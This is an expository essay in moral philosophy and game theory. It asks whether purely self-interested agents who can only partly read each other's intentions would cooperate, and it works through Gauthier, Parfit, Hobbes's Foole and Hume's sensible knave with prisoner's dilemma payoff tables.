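# When Deception and Coercion Are Rational: Self-Interested Agents Who Cannot Reliably Read Each Other's Intentions

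## The question: can agents who care only for themselves cooperate?

Philosophers and economists have long asked whether agents who care only about themselves would cooperate. Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century and David Gauthier in the twentieth argued that they would, because keeping agreements benefits them more in the end than breaking them. Critics reply that this is true only when others can see what an agent is planning. An agent who can hide a plan to cheat, or who is strong enough to take what it wants, seems to have a better option than cooperation. Much of the dispute is therefore about what people can know of one another's intentions. Most of the examples in this debate come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

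### An exchange that nobody enforces

Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one. Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. They have never met, and they agree by letter to post their caps to each other on the same day. Both would gain from the swap, but each would most like to own both caps. No court would enforce an agreement over a cap, and they do not expect to deal with each other again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) uses this example to illustrate a difficulty that any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome or avoid.

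Suppose each of them values the other's cap at twice their own. If a person's own cap is worth 1/3, the other's is worth 2/3, both together are worth 1, and having no cap is worth 0. Bill's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rose posts her cap | Rose keeps her cap |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill posts his cap** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Bill keeps his cap** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Rose posts her cap, Bill gets 2/3 by posting his and 1 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets 0 by posting and 1/3 by keeping. Keeping is better either way, so game theorists say that it *dominates* posting. If Bill thinks Rose will post with probability *p*, he expects 2*p*/3 from posting and 1/3 + 2*p*/3 from keeping, so keeping is better by 1/3 whatever *p* is. Rose reasons the same way, so both keep their caps and get 1/3, when both could have had 2/3 by posting.

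This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which posting the cap is cooperating and keeping it is defecting. The payoffs 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 are one convenient choice, but any others would work as long as exploiting a cooperator beats mutual cooperation, which beats mutual defection, which beats cooperating alone. Historians usually credit the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners, each of whom does better by confessing whatever the other does, although both do better if both stay silent than if both confess.

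The problem also arises in groups larger than two. In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) imagines a community of ten in which each member can pay $5 for a unit of some public good, and each unit is worth $1 to every member. If *n* of the others pay, a member gains *n* − 4 dollars by paying and *n* dollars by not paying. If all ten paid, each would gain $5. But each member always gains more by not paying, so if they all seek the largest return, nobody pays and they all get nothing.

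Gauthier warns that it is too quick to conclude from this that self-interest defeats itself. As a pair, Bill and Rose do worse than they could have, but Bill could not have done better for himself by posting his cap, and neither could Rose, because each suffers from the other's choice. To convince Bill that he has reasoned badly, one must show that he himself would have done better by reasoning differently.

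If Bill is going to keep his cap regardless, Rose's intention affects what he ends up with but not what he should do. It matters to his choice if he is willing to honour the agreement provided that she does. It also matters, even to someone wholly selfish, when one party has to act before the other. David Hume described two neighbouring farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each could use the other's help, but neither feels any kindness for the other, and the one who would have to help first expects nothing in return. So neither helps, and in Hume's words, "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security."

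An honest person may still doubt that the other party will keep a promise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics*, Claudia and Laura exchange promises, and Claudia must perform first. Even if Claudia thinks that people ought to keep their promises, she has reason to hold back if she suspects that Laura will take the benefit and do nothing. With the payoffs from the cap exchange, Claudia gets 2/3 if Laura reciprocates, 0 if Laura does not, and 1/3 if she never starts, so going first is better for her only if she thinks the chance that Laura will reciprocate is greater than one half.

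### Egoism and its weaker relative

A *rational egoist* chooses whatever best serves its own ends and gives no weight to others' welfare for its own sake. Economists usually understand rational choice as doing as well as possible by some measure, and Gauthier points out that this leaves open what the measure is. A saint can therefore be rational in this sense too. An egoist's measure is how well things go for the egoist. This rules out envy and spite, because they are hostile interests in how other people fare.

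An egoist lacks *social preferences*, which are concerns for others' welfare, or for treating them fairly, that are not a means to the agent's own benefit. Rosas (2013), in *Rationality and Deceit*, gives two conditions for such a preference to count as altruistic. Its content must be the welfare of one or more other people, and the agent must not want that welfare merely as a means, which they would stop wanting if they could do equally well another way. A grocer who wants her customers to be healthy because healthy customers spend more meets the first condition but not the second. Rosas also counts a motive to treat others fairly as a basic social preference, and someone can have this motive even toward a person they dislike.

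Social preferences can remove the dilemma. Suppose Bill values each unit of Rose's payoff at *w* units of his own. If she posts her cap, posting his is worth 2/3 + 2*w*/3 to him and keeping it is worth 1. If she keeps hers, posting is worth *w* and keeping is worth 1/3 + *w*/3. Posting is worth more in both cases when *w* exceeds one half, so Bill will then post his cap whatever he expects Rose to do.

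Economists often use a weaker assumption than egoism. Liberty Fund's *Philip Wicksteed on “non-tuism” in economic relations (1910)* reproduces the passage in which the English economist argued that "non-tuism", rather than egoism, is the mark of an economic relation. A non-tuistic agent (from the Latin *tu*, "you") takes no interest in the interests of the person on the other side of the deal. Wicksteed did not consider this selfish, and thought that altruists would value the freedom to trade on such terms as much as egoists do. For example, a woman who buys grain for a famine charity may bargain very hard with the merchant for the sake of other people.

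Gauthier's usage is close to Wicksteed's. His "egoist" is anyone whose interests are not necessarily linked to other people's, and he concedes that this includes people with other-directed aims, such as the charity's buyer. Rosas, however, treats a non-tuistic agent as one who lacks social preferences. The buyer is a counterexample, because she has a strong social preference that doesn't extend to the merchant. This mistake does little damage to Rosas's case, since she has as much to gain from cheating the merchant as a selfish buyer would, and perhaps a better excuse because lives are at stake. But it does affect what counts as evidence, because generosity to strangers in need does not show that people would hold back from deceiving a business partner.

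Theorists who try to derive morality from agreement have a reason to assume non-tuism, meaning that the parties take no interest in one another's welfare. If the parties already cared about one another, the derivation would assume part of its conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* reports Hubin's 1991 objection that real people do have wider concerns, so they may be unwilling to comply with a bargain that only agents without those concerns would have made. Dimock, by contrast, warned in 1999 that if fellow feeling enters the bargaining, others can exploit those who have the most of it. She had in mind women raised to put other people first.

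### Reading other people

*Mind-reading* here means inferring another agent's intentions, motives or character from outward signs, such as a facial expression, a tone of voice or a record of past conduct. Intentions, motives and character differ, and an intention can change. Rose may sincerely intend on Sunday to post her cap and change her mind on Monday, so someone who read her correctly on Sunday would still lose a cap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma raises the question of why anybody should expect a player to carry out an intention, however visible, once there is a benefit in ignoring it. Knowing the player's character would help predict whether they will carry it out, but character is harder to see than intention.

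Readability comes in three grades. Agents are *transparent* if others read their intentions without error, *translucent*, in Gauthier's term, if others do better than chance but make mistakes, and *opaque* if others do no better than chance. Suppose half of a hundred strangers intend to cooperate. An observer judging which ones do will be right about all hundred if they are transparent, perhaps seventy if they are translucent, and about fifty if they are opaque. The observer can do worse than chance if the strangers set out to mislead, and Rosas gives this possibility great weight.

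An agent can misjudge its partner in two ways. If it trusts a defector, it gets 0 instead of the 1/3 it would have got by being cautious. If it takes an honest partner for a cheat and the exchange does not happen, it gets 1/3 instead of 2/3. With these payoffs, either mistake leaves the agent worse off by 1/3.

Nobody thinks people are transparent, but firms and countries may come closer, according to the same entry, because they often have to deliberate in public before they act. The philosopher Peter Danielson modelled the extreme case, in which agents are computer programs that can read and run one another's code.

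### Deceiving and coercing

*Deception* is deliberately causing a false belief, in this dispute mostly about one's own intention to cooperate. If Bill writes that he has posted his cap when it is still in his hall, Rose sends hers expecting 2/3 and ends with 0. Bill is then a *pretender*, an agent who gives signs of an intention to cooperate in order to exploit anyone who believes them. *Coercion* is getting one's way by force or threat, so that the other party yields to avoid something worse. If Bill had instead threatened to break Rose's windows, she would have given up the same cap to save them, without any false belief about the bargain.

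Deception requires the victim to misread the deceiver's intentions, whereas coercion requires an advantage in power, and an open threat tends to work better when the victim can see that the coercer means it. Rosas nevertheless traces both to imperfect mind-reading, saying that it makes deception and "several forms of coercion" rational for agents without social preferences. That is plausible for an ambush, or for a bluff, which is both a threat and a deception, but much less obvious for a strong party that is open about what it wants.

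Theories of the social contract usually start by forbidding force and fraud in the making of an agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on contractarianism gives the prudential reason that a party who signs under threat of violence is no better off than with no contract at all, so nobody can rely on the signature. The entry adds that the line between coerced and voluntary agreement is a fine one, since a person may also accept bad terms because the alternative is destitution.

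### Why have social preferences at all?

Rosas starts from the premise that humans have social preferences, citing evidence from experimental economics. Economists and game theorists expect even *homo economicus*, the self-interested agent of their models, to cooperate when the same parties meet repeatedly. Gauthier extends the claim to single encounters between people who can read each other reasonably well. If self-interested agents already have reason to cooperate, concern for others seems unnecessary, and Rosas finds it puzzling that humans have it.

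One possible answer is that social preferences are a backup. Gauthier grants that moral feeling, not calculation, usually moves people to behave well, and he uses the calculation to show that the feeling is not foolish. Some people might be able to act on the calculation alone, but Rosas observes that a mind may well contain more than one mechanism for a task as important to survival as cooperation.

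Social preferences may instead correct a defect in human reasoning. Cooperation often requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit, and people give too little weight to later benefits. A perfectly rational egoist would cooperate without help from the emotions, but actual humans need concern for others to keep them from giving in to the immediate temptation. Rosas attributes this explanation to the economist Robert Frank and the philosopher Richard Joyce.

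Rosas himself argues that rational agents without social preferences do not cooperate, because they foresee that they will do better by deceiving or coercing others. In his account, natural selection had to add social preferences to the rational mind before humans could cooperate. He credits earlier versions of the argument to Mary Gibson and Jean Hampton and gives it an evolutionary setting.

This third explanation is the claim at issue, and it is bolder than the other two. Suppose a population lost its social preferences but became perfectly rational. If those preferences were only a backup, or only a remedy for impatience, cooperation should survive. If Rosas is right, cooperation should collapse, and greater intelligence would not prevent this, because the agents would have good reasons to defect.

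## The view that partly readable intentions make cooperation rational

Bill kept his cap because keeping it left him better off whatever Rose did. Gauthier accepts this, but argues that the way Bill makes his choices also affects how other people treat him. Suppose he and Rose meet before they post anything, and Rose can tell that he keeps agreements only when doing so benefits him. She will keep her cap, and Bill will miss an exchange that a more trustworthy person would have got. Gauthier argues that an egoist makes the most of his opportunities but has poorer ones, so by his own standard he would do better as a different kind of agent. Gauthier gave the argument its fullest form in his book *Morals by Agreement* (1986).

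### Two kinds of agent

A *straightforward maximizer* always takes the action that benefits him most at the time, even if he has agreed to do otherwise. A *constrained maximizer* keeps fair agreements with agents she expects to keep them too, even when breaking them would benefit her more.

*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) quotes and simplifies the full definition. She will consider a joint plan if, with everyone carrying it out, she would do at least as well as if everyone pursued their own advantage separately, and would get roughly what a fair bargain would give her. She does her part only if she expects to end up better off than if nobody cooperated. Gauthier's theory of fair bargains has a proviso meant to exclude those that rest on coercion, but in the cap exchange the fair plan is simply that both people post.

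The straightforward maximizer compares posting his cap with keeping it, so he never posts. The constrained maximizer compares posting with the 1/3 she would get if neither of them posted, so she posts whenever she thinks the other party is more likely than not to do the same. She can see as well as he can that she would get more by keeping her cap, but she is disposed not to take advantage of that.

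This does not make her an altruist. She may care nothing for the other party, and she keeps her cap, just as he would, when she expects them to cheat. She is not protecting her reputation either, because Gauthier applies the argument to a person who knows she will face such a situation only once in her life and so has no future partners to impress.

Gauthier's argument would fail if he compared only the acts of posting and keeping, because keeping always brings the agent more. But other people can respond to an egoist's disposition before he acts, so he can ask which disposition would bring him the most. If the answer is constrained maximization, he has a selfish reason to stop choosing selfishly, and Gauthier calls this choice "the egoist's last act as an egoist." In the 1986 book, the choice is a device for finding out which disposition serves its owner best, and nobody has to literally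 make it.

### When intentions are transparent

Let *u*₂ be the payoff from mutual cooperation and *u*₁ the payoff from mutual defection. An agent who exploits a cooperator gets 1, and the exploited cooperator gets 0. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Suppose everyone can see what everyone else is disposed to do.

Nobody cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so he gets *u*₁ from every encounter. A constrained maximizer gets *u*₂ when she meets another of her kind, and otherwise defects and gets *u*₁. On average she can expect

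*u*₁ + *r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁).

This is more than *u*₁ as long as there is at least one other constrained maximizer. If one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, she gets 0.37 and he gets 0.33 under the standard payoffs. If there are no others, she does exactly as well as he does, so the disposition never leaves her worse off when agents are transparent.

Mintoff points out that this shows only that constrained maximization beats straightforward maximization, and that people might have other dispositions. If some people cooperate with everyone, for example, an agent who exploited them but cooperated with constrained maximizers would do better than a constrained maximizer who cooperated with both. So constrained maximization may not be the best disposition available.

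The reasoning also has a gap when two constrained maximizers meet. Each will cooperate if she expects the other to, but even if both know this, neither will necessarily form that expectation, and both may keep waiting. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with anyone she believes to be a constrained maximizer would be circular. Mintoff discusses a repair by the philosopher Richmond Campbell, in which she looks for some other property that she has herself, such as being ready to cooperate once the other person has done so. A straightforward maximizer lacks this property, because once he has Rose's cap he gains nothing by sending his own. Two people who both have the property, and can see that they do, then have a definite reason to cooperate.

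### When intentions are translucent

People sometimes misjudge each other, so Gauthier needs a version of the argument that allows for mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer will mistake him for a constrained one and be exploited. In all other encounters both parties defect and get *u*₁.

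With probability *rp*, a constrained maximizer meets another, they recognise each other, and she gains an extra *u*₂ − *u*₁. With probability (1 − *r*)*q*, she meets a straightforward maximizer who takes her in, and she gets 0 and so loses the *u*₁ she would otherwise have had. Her expected payoff is

*u*₁ + *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) − (1 − *r*)*q*·*u*₁.

A straightforward maximizer gets *u*₁ unless he exploits someone. The chance of that is *rq*, and it brings him an extra 1 − *u*₁, so his expected payoff is

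*u*₁ + *rq*(1 − *u*₁).

She does better than he does if *rp*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) is greater than *rq*(1 − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*q*·*u*₁. Dividing both sides by *rq*(*u*₂ − *u*₁) gives the condition

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*₁)/(*u*₂ − *u*₁) + (1 − *r*)*u*₁/[*r*(*u*₂ − *u*₁)].

The first term on the right is the gain from exploiting someone divided by the gain from cooperating with them. It is always more than 1, since exploitation brings the larger gain. So even when almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, recognition has to be more likely than exploitation, and the margin has to be wider when cheating is more tempting. The second term reflects the danger of meeting a cheat, and it grows without limit as constrained maximizers become rarer.

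With the standard payoffs, the first term is 2 and the second is (1 − *r*)/*r*, so *p*/*q* must be greater than 1 + 1/*r*. The table shows this threshold for several populations, and the expected payoffs when *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2, so *p*/*q* is 4.

| Share of constrained maximizers (*r*) | *p*/*q* must exceed | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|
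| 9/10 | 2.1 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| 3/4 | 2.3 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

The two dispositions do equally well when a third of the population are constrained maximizers, and constrained maximization does better only above that share. When constrained maximizers are only a tenth of the population, one who trusts everyone who seems honest expects less than the 0.33 she would get by trusting nobody. If she knew how rare constrained maximizers were, she would stop cooperating, as the definition allows, because most people who seemed honest would cheat. She would avoid the loss, but she would then act exactly as a straightforward maximizer does and gain nothing from her disposition.

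The value of *p* is lower than the accuracy with which people judge each other, because two people must both judge correctly before they cooperate. Suppose everyone judges a stranger's disposition correctly 70 per cent of the time, and that the two parties' judgements are independent. Then *p* is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, while *q* is 0.3. The ratio is about 1.6, which is too low for constrained maximizers to do better in any population, because the threshold never falls below 2. With 80 per cent accuracy the ratio is 3.2, and they do better if they are more than about 45 per cent of the population. With 90 per cent accuracy the ratio is 8.1, and they need to be more than about 14 per cent.

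These figures assume that if only one of two constrained maximizers recognises the other, neither cooperates. In practice, the one who recognises the other may cooperate while the other defects, so that one exploits the other by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves Gauthier's model by allowing for this. With the standard payoffs, the change favours constrained maximizers, because an accident gives one of them 1 and the other 0, an average of 1/2, whereas mutual defection gives each 1/3. An accuracy of 70 per cent is then enough if more than three quarters of the population are constrained maximizers. So whether cooperation is rational at moderate accuracy depends on what happens when only one party recognises the other. It also depends on the payoffs, because in some prisoner's dilemmas the two payoffs from exploitation average less than the payoff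 from mutual defection.

Whether people meet the condition is a question of fact. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier judges that they are translucent enough and that enough of them are disposed to cooperate. Sugden, in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, sees signs of strain in the theory, because its account of perfectly rational agents in an abstract game now depends on informal guesses about actual people. Gauthier acknowledges this dependence. He accepts that it "would not pay to be a constrained maximizer" in a world of "Fooles", the name he takes from Hobbes for people who break agreements whenever they would benefit from doing so.

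Gauthier also has some grounds for expecting the odds to improve. Because cooperation is valuable, he expects people who want it to get better at judging others and at showing their own dispositions. But a pretender has just as much reason to try to raise *q*, and the formula treats both probabilities as given.

Gauthier considers the suggestion that a clever egoist should only pretend to be a constrained maximizer. He grants that this may sometimes be the best policy, but denies that anyone can show that it always must be. Other people may be too good at detecting the pretence, or keeping it up may be too great a strain. According to Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Gauthier later gave up the claim that people cannot deceive each other, and argued instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely outweigh the disadvantage of keeping promises one could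 have broken. Parfit asks what those benefits are if an insincere promise would have worked just as well. He doubts that peace of mind and a good conscience are enough. In the model, at least, he is right, because a constrained maximizer's only advantage is that people believe her more often than they believe a cheat, and she loses it if a pretender can win the same trust.

### From a rational disposition to a rational act

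Suppose people are readable enough, and Bill has become a constrained maximizer. Rose's cap arrives in the post. Bill can now send his own and get 2/3, or keep both and get 1. Even if it was rational for him to become the kind of person who sends the cap, why is it rational to send it?

Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh outlines the argument in two steps. First, it is rational to acquire the disposition to cooperate because it benefits one in dealings with people who share it. Second, once one has the disposition, it is rational to act on it towards those people. Parfit accepts that the first step may be sound but rejects the second, because he thinks it can be rational to give oneself a disposition that then leads one to act irrationally.

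One of his examples has two people on a desert island who can read each other perfectly. The man keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the woman obeys him. She can avoid becoming his slave only by turning herself into someone who ignores threats, since he will then see that threatening her is pointless. She succeeds, but in a momentary lapse he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that one had good reason to acquire, it is rational for her to refuse, even though they will both die.

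Gauthier at first accepted this conclusion. Later he held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it has made one's life go better. The threat gives the islander reason to think that her disposition has not done so, so she can rationally hand over the coconut. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring an earlier threat saved her life, which means the disposition has done her more good than harm, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The revised principle still requires her to refuse and be killed, even though she could soon be free.

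Gauthier could avoid this in the islander's case by saying that acting on a disposition is rational only while having it still makes one's life go better. But this principle would undermine his case for keeping agreements, because it would also permit Bill to cheat. Bill's trustworthiness was useful to him while Rose was deciding whether to post her cap. Now that the cap has arrived, he would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to keep both, if nobody found out.

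In another of Parfit's cases, taken from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. While insane, he burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. The robber saw him take the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to burn the manuscripts to convince him. Yet on Gauthier's view burning them is rational, because the act comes from a disposition the man benefited from having. Parfit finds this very hard to believe.

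Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, gives a reply that depends less on dispositions. He returns to Hume's two farmers and supposes that the one whose crops ripen first will sell his farm after the harvest and retire to Florida, so that farmer need not worry about his reputation or about next year. The farmer is a poor deceiver and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so he will get help only if he sincerely assures his neighbour that he will return it. But he cannot sincerely say this if he believes he will have sufficient reason not to return the help. If the only reasons he recognises are the future consequences of each act, he has to harvest alone.

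Gauthier therefore proposes that the farmer should decide what he has reason to do by comparing whole courses of action. The most profitable course would be to give a sincere assurance, get the help and then leave for Florida. The farmer could do each of these things, since he might change his mind after the harvest. But he cannot *choose* them together, because if he already intends to leave without helping, his assurance is not sincere. Of the courses he can choose, the best for him is to give the assurance and keep it, and in Gauthier's view this is his reason for helping with the neighbour's harvest.

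An objector, who Gauthier says "might be" Parfit, might answer that the farmer should get himself to believe, falsely, that he will have good reason to return the help. He could then give the assurance sincerely, and breaking it would still be rational. Gauthier finds it troubling that someone whose aim is for his life to go well should do worse by acting successfully on the reasons this aim gives him. He wants an account of reasons that reduces this conflict, though he concedes that none can remove it entirely, because people deliberate at different times and things look different at each.

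Parfit sees no problem here. If somebody rewards irrationality, being irrational is beneficial, and a good theory of rationality should imply this. He also denies that acts such as returning the help are a necessary part of a successful plan. The farmer needed the intention because it got him his neighbour's labour, and bringing in the neighbour's corn afterwards is an unwelcome side effect of having had to form it.

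Parfit's argument about what it is rational to do seems stronger than Gauthier's, but their disagreement matters less to whether self-interested agents will cooperate. Parfit points out that under the ordinary theory of self-interest, too, people should become trustworthy when this would be best for them. An egoist who accepted that theory and managed to become trustworthy would keep agreements, while thinking each time that he was being irrational. Whether he could manage this depends partly on psychology. Gauthier believes it is hard to form an intention that one expects to have no reason to carry out, and Parfit replies that it is also hard to believe something merely because the belief would be useful.

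The greater danger to cooperation is a disposition that its owner can drop. If Rose correctly reads a disposition that the other person later drops, she is no better protected than if she had read an intention that later changed. Gauthier needs people to be able to judge how long a disposition will last as well as whether it is there now, and the formula has no separate term for how long it will last.

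### When everyone chooses a disposition

The calculations so far show what one person should do when the share of constrained maximizers, *r*, is already fixed. Franssen objects that they apply only to a single agent who enters a population of simple rule-followers, who keep to their dispositions and do not choose them rationally. But Gauthier's theory is supposed to be about rational agents dealing with one another. If the others are also choosing their dispositions rationally, *r* depends on what they decide, which in turn depends on what they expect everyone else to decide.

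Mintoff discusses the same difficulty as a charge of inconsistency. When Gauthier's agents decide whether to cooperate, they treat other people's choices as responsive to theirs. When they choose a disposition, they treat other people's dispositions as fixed. Gauthier could answer that the choice of a disposition is only a device and that what matters is which disposition is best to have. Mintoff replies that Gauthier would still have to explain why the others' dispositions should count as fixed.

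The effect is easiest to see with two people. Suppose Bill and Rose each choose a disposition before they meet, with *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2 as in the earlier table. Bill's expected payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Rose chooses constrained | Rose chooses straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill chooses constrained** | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| **Bill chooses straightforward** | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.33 |

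This is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because Rose and Bill each do best to match the other's choice. It is stable for both to choose constrained maximization, and also for both to choose straightforward maximization. Both are better off if they both choose constrained maximization, but Bill should choose it only if he thinks there is more than one chance in three that Rose will, and the same holds for her. If agents are transparent, the 0.27 and 0.47 both become 0.33, and Bill has nothing to lose by choosing constrained maximization. But people are not transparent, and Franssen concludes that two rational agents will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions.

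Gauthier has still turned a game in which defecting was better whatever the other person did into one in which cooperation can sustain itself once people expect it. Sugden reads his conclusion as practical advice to be a constrained maximizer in the world as it is. On his reading, the advice is already good, becomes even better as more people follow it, and leaves everyone better off if everyone does. This can all be true even if two strangers cannot work out by reason alone which disposition to choose.

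The advice doesn't help in a population where almost everyone is a straightforward maximizer. With *p*/*q* at 4, agents who became constrained maximizers would do worse than the others until about a third of the population had changed, so no one has a selfish reason to go first. Rosas's imagined population, perfectly rational and without social preferences, could therefore keep cooperating if its members were already constrained maximizers and could read one another well enough, but Gauthier's argument gives them no reason to change if they began as straightforward maximizers.

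## The view that repeated dealings and reputation are enough

Straightforward maximizers may not need a new disposition if they have some reason to care what happens after the exchange. If Bill and Rose swap caps every year, Bill can keep his word this year so that he has a partner next year. Rose only has to know what he did last time and what he would lose by cheating her, not what his character is like. On this view, reputation makes cooperation rational without the readable intentions that Gauthier relied on.

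### The Foole and Hobbes's answer

Hobbes took up the opposite case in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter "Of Other Laws of Nature" (reproduced by Standard Ebooks). His "Foole" says in his heart that "there is no such thing as justice". The Foole accepts that people make covenants and call it unjust to break them, but he asks whether breaking one may sometimes be reasonable, given that everyone has to look after himself. His boldest example is a man who could win a kingdom by treachery and would then be too powerful for anyone to punish.

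Hobbes thinks that if neither party has any security that the other will perform, their promises do not bind them. He therefore limits the Foole's question to cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power can make him perform. For example, Rose's cap is already in Bill's hall, and Bill will gain nothing more from this exchange by sending his own.

Hobbes replies that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a reckless gamble is unreasonable even if it succeeds. He adds that nobody can survive a condition of war without allies. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, and no group would knowingly accept or keep such an ally. If he does stay in a group, it is because of its members' errors, which "a man cannot reasonably reckon upon". A rebel who tries to take the kingdom has no good reason to expect success, and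 if he succeeds, he teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

A breach reveals something about the person who commits it only to people who find out. Rosas therefore objects that Hobbes's answer works only if the Foole cannot deceive others. This is a little too strong, because even a small chance of discovery may deter the Foole where exclusion means death. But Hobbes is wrong to claim that nobody can reckon on other people's errors, since an egoist can estimate how often his neighbours overlook a breach, as he would any other risk.

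### Retaliation and the folk theorem

In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) finds much the same defence of promise-keeping in Hume. The two farmers who lost their harvests reasoned as if they would never need each other again. If they look ahead to later harvests, each can return the other's help without feeling any kindness towards him, because he wants help next year too. In Hume's words, anyone who breaks a promise risks "the penalty of never being trusted again".

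Suppose Bill and Rose repeat their exchange indefinitely, and let *d* be the weight each gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. This weight reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. If they are perfectly patient, *d* is the probability of another round, so a *d* of 0.9 means they can expect ten rounds in all.

Each of them cooperates until the other defects, and from then on defects for ever. If Bill always cooperates, he gets 2/3 in every round, which is worth (2/3)/(1 − *d*) in total. If he cheats now, he gets 1 in this round and 1/3 in every later one. Cooperating is at least as good for him when

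(2/3)/(1 − *d*) ≥ 1 + (*d*/3)/(1 − *d*),

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/2. Cheating gains him 1/3 today and costs him 1/3 in every round after that, so it doesn't pay if all the later rounds together matter to him at least as much as this one. Rose's threat is believable even if she is an egoist, because once she expects Bill to defect for ever, defecting is her own best response.

This is a simple case of the *folk theorem*. The theorem is roughly that players who give enough weight to the future can sustain any pattern of play in an indefinitely repeated game that gives each of them, on average, more than they could secure if the others tried to keep their payoff as low as possible. Players sustain a pattern when nobody would gain by being the only one to depart from it. *The Invisible Foole* (Vanderschraaf 2009) recounts that John Nash proved the first such result in 1950 but never published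 it. The theorem got its name because game theorists discussed such results for years before proofs appeared in print.

The theorem also allows many outcomes other than honesty. Bill and Rose could defect in every round, since neither would gain by cooperating alone. Or Rose could defect in every third round while Bill always cooperates, which would give her an average of 7/9 and him 4/9. If *d* is 0.9 and the alternative is permanent defection, Bill does better to accept this. Vanderschraaf, following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, therefore argues that the theorem shows the Foole only that keeping covenants can be rational, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that it must be. Even this weaker result is a problem for Rosas, who expects cooperation among egoists to collapse.

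### Hume's Sensible Knave

Hume described a more careful opponent, the "sensible knave", in the closing section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (*Conclusion*, Hume Texts Online). The knave agrees that honesty is a good general policy, and would not cheat Rose if she could tell everyone about it. But he thinks the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". Retaliation cannot deter him from cheating that nobody detects.

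Let *m* be the probability that a single breach comes to light, and suppose that everyone then refuses to cooperate with the Knave for ever. Cheating gains him 1/3 now. With probability *m*, it costs him 1/3 in every later round, and those rounds together carry *d*/(1 − *d*) times the weight of the present one. He therefore gains by cheating when

*m* < (1 − *d*)/*d*.

| Weight on the next round (*d*) | Rounds expected, if *d* is the chance of another | Cheating pays if the chance of discovery is below |
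|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.6 | 2.5 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1% |

When *d* is 0.9, the Knave does better to be honest even if people miss almost nine breaches in ten. If exclusion left him with nothing, instead of the 1/3 he gets from mutual defection, the share of breaches they would need to catch would fall by half, to under 6 per cent. Reputation can therefore restrain egoists who are quite bad at catching one another, as long as they expect to go on dealing and the penalty lasts.

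But the Knave's chance of discovery varies from one dealing to the next. He can keep his word in front of witnesses and break it when there are none. He also has more reason than an honest person to protect his good name, because it gives him these safe opportunities to cheat. If he could cheat without risk in one dealing out of ten, he would average 0.70 a round instead of 0.67. In the other nine, he would cheat only if *m* were below about 10 per cent.

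Hume admits that it is "a little difficult" to find an answer that satisfies the Knave. He appeals partly to peace of mind and to most people's dislike of treachery, which a rational egoist may not share. But he also warns that cheating is imprudent, because knaves plan to cheat "with moderation and secrecy", then give in to some tempting opportunity and lose everyone's trust for good.

The warning is a good one for people who overrate their own cunning. With *d* at 0.9, a Knave who thinks his chance of discovery is 5 per cent when it is really 20 per cent will, on average, lose by cheating. But a Knave whose neighbours eventually found him out was not necessarily unwise. If each breach really has a 5 per cent chance of discovery, there is about a 64 per cent chance that at least one of twenty will come to light, even though each was a good bet when he made it.

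### The cheat who plans to leave

Rosas points out that every series of dealings ends. He imagines an experienced cheat who chooses his last round in advance, earns people's trust until then, cheats on a large scale and disappears. Even if the whole town knows the next morning, so that *m* is 1, he will not be there to suffer for it. In that round his own *d* is 0, while his partners think it is 0.9. Earning their trust required no great sacrifice, since he got 2/3 in each earlier round, just as honest people did.

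The size of the last deal also matters. Suppose one exchange is *k* times as large as usual, so that cheating in it gains *k*/3. If *d* is 0.9, someone who intends to stay will still cheat when *k* is more than 9, even if discovery is certain and exclusion is permanent.

A last round that everyone knows about harms cooperation much more. Nobody has a selfish reason to cooperate in it, so cooperating in the round before cannot bring any reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The philosopher Gregory Kavka and Skyrms, whose argument Vanderschraaf summarises, showed that this holds even with a limit of a million dealings, which nobody expects to reach. Perfectly rational egoists would still never cooperate, provided that all of them know the limit, know that the others are rational, and know that everyone else knows these things too.

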